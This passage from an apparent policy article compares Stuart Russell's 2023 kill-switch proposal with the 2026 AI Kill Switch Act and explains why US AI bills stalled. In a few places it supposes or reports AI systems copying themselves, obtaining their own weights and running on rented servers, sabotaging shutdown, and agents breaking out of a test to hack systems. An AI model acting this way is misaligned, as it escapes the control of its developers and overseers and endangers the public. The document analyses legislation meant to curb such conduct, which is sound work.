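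The bill closest in name to one of the professors' proposals is the AI Kill Switch Act, H.R. 9917, which Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced on 23 July 2026. At the 2023 hearing, Russell had asked for a "kill switch" that providers would have to use on any system that copied itself or hacked into other machines. In writing he called this a termination obligation and credited it to guidelines that the Center for AI and Digital Policy, a research and advocacy group, had developed in 2018.

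The right-hand column below comes from the text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026).

| | Russell, July 2023 | Kill Switch Act, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who needs a switch | Every AI provider | Companies that earned at least $500 million in the previous year from a system whose development used more than $100 million of computing power |
| What it must stop | The system, its copies and any active software it has created | The company's system; it must be able to stop the system running, cut off users, suspend accounts and shut it down |
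| What sets it off | The provider detects certain behaviour, such as self-copying | The Homeland Security secretary may order action after an incident, such as loss of control, sabotage of a shutdown, or unintended conduct that kills ten people or does $100 million of damage |
| Proof that it works | The provider must have a "demonstrably effective" mechanism | The department publishes voluntary standards and checks compliance after an order |
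| Penalty | Withdrawal from the market, possibly with fines | Up to $2 million a day, or $20 million a day for defying an order |

If a company's model obtained its own weights without permission and started a copy on a rented server, Russell's rule would require the company to shut down both as soon as it detected this. Under the Act, the model's access to its weights would count as a loss-of-control scenario, which the company would have to report to the department within 15 days of learning of it. The secretary, after consulting the Commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence, could then order a proportionate response. The company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours but would have to obey in the meantime. The Act would not require the company to shut anything down before it received an order.

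Neither version solves the problem of copies. Russell's mechanism had to work on copies, but he did not explain how a company would reach one on a computer that somebody else controls. The Act does not mention copies, and its list of required abilities refers to the company's own technology. It may exclude developers that only publish their weights for download, because it applies only to companies that offer their systems through a hosted service or something similar. It would also exempt a developer with a dangerous model and little revenue.

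Russell's recall rule would have kept a faulty system off the market until the company had permanently fixed it. The Act sets no conditions for restarting a system after a shutdown, so a company could comply with an order, wait, and ask the department to lift it. Companies would therefore have less reason to pay for the safety research that Russell hoped to force.

The Act matches one of Russell's arguments, whether or not its sponsors knew of it. He wrote that Congress could not keep up with AI unless it gave an agency power to make rules, and he pointed out that the European Union had to add a section on language models to its AI law partway through drafting. Under the Act, the Homeland Security secretary would update the definitions of covered companies and systems every year.

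### The test that may not count

In *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026), the sponsors said their bill addressed the Hugging Face break-in. They also cited Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which the Commerce Department had taken out of use under an export law because of their hacking abilities. But the Act covers only incidents "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", and the break-in began during a test.

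The Act defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, so a lawyer could argue that the exemption ended when the agents reached the internet. OpenAI could reply that "other structured testing" has no such limit. If that reply held, the company might have had no duty to report the incident, and the department might have had no power to order a shutdown.

The most likely explanation is timing. The text on Lieu's website is stamped 13 July 2026. Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) dates OpenAI's disclosure to 21 July, the Tuesday before the bill was introduced. The drafters had apparently finished at least this version before the public knew about the break-in, so the incident explains the bill's publicity better than its contents.

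Three figures in Lieu and Moran's Act also appear in California bills. SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required developers to be able to shut down models that cost more than $100 million to train. SB 53, which became law in 2025, places its heaviest duties on companies with more than $500 million in revenue and allows 15 days for reporting serious incidents. Bengio and Russell had publicly supported SB 1047, so their views may have reached the House indirectly, but neither the Act nor the sponsors' announcement names any professor. The supporters quoted in the announcement include a staff member of the Future of Life Institute, which Tegmark leads.

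### Where each request stands

| Request | Academics who made it | Furthest point in Congress |
|---|---|---|
| New agency or licences | Marcus, Russell, Bengio, Tegmark | Licences in the 2023 framework; a new department in the superintelligence ban |
| Safety review before release | Marcus, Russell, Bengio | Compulsory tests without a pass mark in the Risk Evaluation Act; approval in the superintelligence ban |
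| Power to shut systems down | Russell, Bengio | The Kill Switch Act |
| Audits and incident reports | Chowdhury, Vallor, Ho, Toner | Audits in the 2023 framework; 15-day reports in the Kill Switch Act |
| Liability and Section 230 | Marcus, Hartzog, Tegmark, Ohm | The Section 230 bill; the Hawley–Murphy bill |
| Notice that one is dealing with AI | Russell | Blumenthal's July 2023 list; a 2025 bill on chatbots |
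| Money for safety research | Marcus, Russell, Bengio | General research money in the Senate roadmap and the House task force's report |
| International agreement | Marcus, Russell, Bengio | A negotiating policy in the superintelligence ban |

Politico reported that Nathaniel Moran introduced a separate incident-reporting bill a month before the Kill Switch Act. The academics who wanted reports hoped that outsiders would learn from them. But the Kill Switch Act would exempt companies' nonpublic submissions from freedom-of-information laws, and Congress would receive a report only after the secretary had issued an order, so university researchers might never see the evidence.

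The reporting duty would also depend on companies noticing what their systems do. According to Sanders's office, OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover the July breach. If OpenAI had then taken the full 15 days to report it, the government might have waited a month to learn of an attack that lasted days.

Russell asked for an "absolute right" to know whenever one is talking to a machine. IBM supported something similar, making this one of the few requests on which a professor and a company agreed from the beginning, but Congress has not enacted it. The proposal now remains mainly in Hawley and Blumenthal's GUARD Act of October 2025, which would require chatbots to identify themselves as non-human.

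Funding for AI research is popular, but much of it pays for more capable systems rather than safer ones. Russell told the senators that the National Science Foundation had only a small programme on safe AI, and that foundations and private individuals paid for most safety research, including part of that programme. Bengio wanted the world to spend as much on safety as on capability, and none of the bills in the first table comes close to that. The Risk Evaluation Act would pay for government testing, which can reveal that a model is dangerous but does not show how to build a safe one.

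Bengio and Russell had wanted an international treaty or a coordinating body with common safety standards. The proposed superintelligence ban would direct the new department and the State Department to negotiate with other countries, but this would not commit any other government to anything, and the president would have to be willing to negotiate.

### Why the bills stalled

No single opponent stopped these bills. Party leaders mattered early on because they decide what reaches the floor. In July 2023, Hawley complained of "absolutely zero movement" towards floor votes on technology bills and asked if the leaders of both parties were willing to act. Schumer was then planning his forums, which produced recommendations to committees that had their own chairs and priorities. Hawley and Blumenthal had held their hearings in a Judiciary subcommittee, but the Senate sent their Risk Evaluation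 Act to the Commerce Committee, which Cruz chaired. Cruz had blocked their Section 230 bill two years earlier and had long argued against heavy regulation of technology.

The sponsors also disagreed about who should regulate AI, as the professors had, so supporters of regulation never had one bill to push. The 2023 framework gave the job to a new independent body, Romney's bill to the Commerce Department, the Risk Evaluation Act to the Energy Department, the Kill Switch Act to Homeland Security and the superintelligence ban to a new department. Politico describes another bipartisan House plan, from Jay Obernolte and the Massachusetts Democrat Lori Trahan, as "very different" from Lieu and Moran's.

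**Industry lobbying** made members cautious. In August 2025 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped launch a political fund with more than $100 million to oppose strict AI rules. A fund that size gives candidates a reason to avoid the issue, but it does not prove that lobbyists killed any particular bill. Lobbying explained less of this caution by September 2026, because Amodei, Altman and Musk all wanted more government oversight than President Trump did, according to Cappelletti. The companies still preferred milder rules than the professors had asked for.

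Disagreement over preemption made both sides distrust any deal on federal legislation. Supporters of a moratorium on state AI laws wanted Congress to override the states, while members who wanted strong protection feared that a weak federal law would replace better state ones. The Senate rejected the moratorium in 2025, so the states kept their powers, which also made it easier for Congress not to act. California, for example, wrote the professors' requests for disclosure and whistleblower protection into state law.

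Fear of losing to China was the argument that reached the highest level of government. Roll Call quotes Trump telling the United Nations in September 2026 that "whoever wins superintelligence wins". According to Casar, some people in the technology industry opposed a compulsory American pause without an international agreement. Sanders answered that Ronald Reagan had negotiated a nuclear treaty with the Soviet Union. Both positions make the bill depend on China, since a ban that only one country observes would not remove the danger, and China could refuse to sign an agreement.

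Friendly countries had the opposite worry, because they depended on American AI and had watched Washington abruptly restrict new models. Politico cites a Reuters report that Secretary of State Marco Rubio had told diplomats to push back on talk of an American "kill switch". Lieu and Moran's bill would let the government order a company to cut off its users, and it does not distinguish between users at home and abroad. A foreign hospital that relies on an American model could therefore see the bill as a threat, even though it is meant to protect Americans.

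Finally, the administration showed that it could stop a product without waiting for Congress to pass any of these bills when it used an export law against Anthropic's models. Lieu called that method awkward and wanted clear authority instead. But members who trusted the president had less reason to write new powers into law, and Trump, who resisted regulation, would probably have vetoed anything as sweeping as Sanders's ban.

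### What lapses in January 2027

Bills that have not become law expire at the end of each two-year Congress, and the present one ends on 3 January 2027. Unless Congress passes them first, the Risk Evaluation Act, the Data Center Moratorium Act, the Kill Switch Act, the superintelligence ban and the Hawley–Murphy bill will lapse then, as Romney's bill and the original Section 230 bill did in January 2025.

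Lieu told CNBC on 6 August that he wanted the Kill Switch Act "across the finish line this year" (*‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year*, 2026). In December, the fastest remaining route was to attach a proposal to a bill that had to pass, such as the annual defence bill, as supporters of preemption had considered doing in 2025.

Sponsors can reintroduce the same text in the new Congress, but it will get a new number and start again in committee. They could also correct the text first. For example, Lieu and Moran could remove the exemption for testing and add conditions for restarting a system. The hearing records and the 2023 framework, which was never a bill, do not expire. A sponsor who wanted to credit Russell or Ohm could cite their testimony in a new bill's findings.
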